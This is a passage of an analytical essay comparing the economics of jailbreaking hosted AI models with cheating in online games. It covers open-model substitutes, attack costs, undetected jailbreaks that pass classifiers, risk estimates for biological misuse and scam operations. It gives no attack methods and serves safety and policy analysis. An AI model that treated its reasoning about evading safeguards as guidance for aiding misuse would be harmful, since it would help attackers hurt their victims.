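An open model doesn't have to be as good as a hosted one to make jailbreaking pointless. It only has to be good enough for the job. This puts a ceiling on what a jailbreak is worth:

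*most a jailbreak is worth = cost of the job with the substitute − cost of running the hosted model*

In AISI's figures, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For those tasks, an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking the hosted model, because the open model does the same job for less, so making the jailbreak ten times as expensive would achieve nothing.

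The weaker model may need more attempts at harder jobs. Suppose Kimi K3 costs $46 per attempt, the same as GLM-5.2, and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs $460 on average. If a hosted model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds 65% of the time, each success costs about $131, before the cost of the jailbreak. Using the hosted model would therefore save about $330 per target, so the $1,200 jailbreak from the earlier examples would pay for itself after four targets. If better safeguards raised the jailbreak's price to $12,000, it would take 37 targets.

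The rate of one in ten comes from a single success, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of failure. Nine failed break-ins at a real company would probably alert somebody, which makes the more reliable model worth more. Where the open model can't do the job at all, as with the 41 browser flaws, it no longer limits the price, and an attacker might pay whatever the result is worth.

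Open models can already do some serious jobs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who can get such exploits from an open model has little reason to jailbreak a hosted one.

A *Valorant* player can't use a *Counter-Strike 2* cheat, however cheap it is. Every *Valorant* cheat has to get past Vanguard, so Riot can raise the price of all of them. An AI company can make only its own model harder to jailbreak, and attackers can switch to another. This difference clearly favors attackers. Even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model keeps an ability from them only until an open model has it too.

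A gap of a few months can still help defenders. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best hosted models to strengthen their systems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Once someone has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever model they have.

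### Who notices the harm

Cheating annoys the other players in the match, and with millions of players, a game company gets a steady supply of reports, even if many are wrong. The victim of a jailbreak usually isn't in the conversation. A company whose network has been broken into can see the intruder's commands but not the chatbot that helped write them. Someone who loses money to a fake investment adviser has no reason to wonder whether a jailbroken model wrote the messages. If someone uses a jailbreak to plan a biological attack, there may be no victims for years.

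This makes it hard for AI companies to know how well their defenses work. EA can estimate the share of *Battlefield 6* matches with a cheater, partly because players report each other. No AI company can give an equivalent figure for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may leave nothing that looks wrong. Outside tests and automated red teaming reveal some of what the monitoring would miss, but they don't measure how often it happens. The lack of witnesses partly cancels the advantage AI companies have from seeing every request.

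### How much failure is acceptable

Cheaters appeared in about 2% of *Battlefield 6* matches at best and more than 5% at worst, and people kept playing. A spoiled match ends in about half an hour. Game companies can therefore aim to make cheating rare rather than eliminate it.

The same success rate could be far too low for the worst kinds of AI misuse. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon and the safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get help. They still need materials, laboratory skill and luck, so suppose only one in 100 of them can carry out an attack. That would mean an average of one attack every ten years. If each attack killed a million people, the average would be 100,000 deaths a year.

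These numbers are invented, and the real chance may be far lower. According to ABC News, Anthropic said its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

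Defenders also get almost no feedback when disasters are rare. EA could see within weeks that its May 2026 detections had worked and then largely stopped working. If AI-assisted biological attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in a three-year period. A company could go that long without an attack and not know whether its safeguards were working or it had been lucky.

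### Most misuse is ordinary

These differences matter most for catastrophic misuse, which is a small part of what AI companies deal with. Anthropic called the cases in its September report the most notable and novel it had found, and said they weren't typical. Scams, propaganda and surveillance generally take sustained work. A scammer gains little from one good message and needs the model to keep writing replies to dozens of victims day after day, much as a cheater with a subscription needs the cheat to keep working.

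The lessons from games fit misuse at scale well. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who wants one answer needs 100 attempts on average. A scammer who wants 1,000 messages a day needs 100,000, and if 5% of attempts lead to a ban, they must replace 5,000 accounts a day. A better jailbreak would require fewer attempts and accounts, but the scammer would need a new one after every patch. Anyone selling jailbreaks would, like a cheat seller, have to recover the cost of each one before it stopped working. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder, which is close to what Riot hopes to do to cheating.

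However, ordinary misuse is also where attackers can most easily find substitutes. Writing a convincing scam message doesn't require the best model, so an open model with its refusals removed is enough. Making a hosted model harder to jailbreak may therefore drive scammers away from it without much reducing the number of scams. Bungie had similar success when sellers stopped offering cheats for *Destiny 2* but kept selling them for other companies' games.
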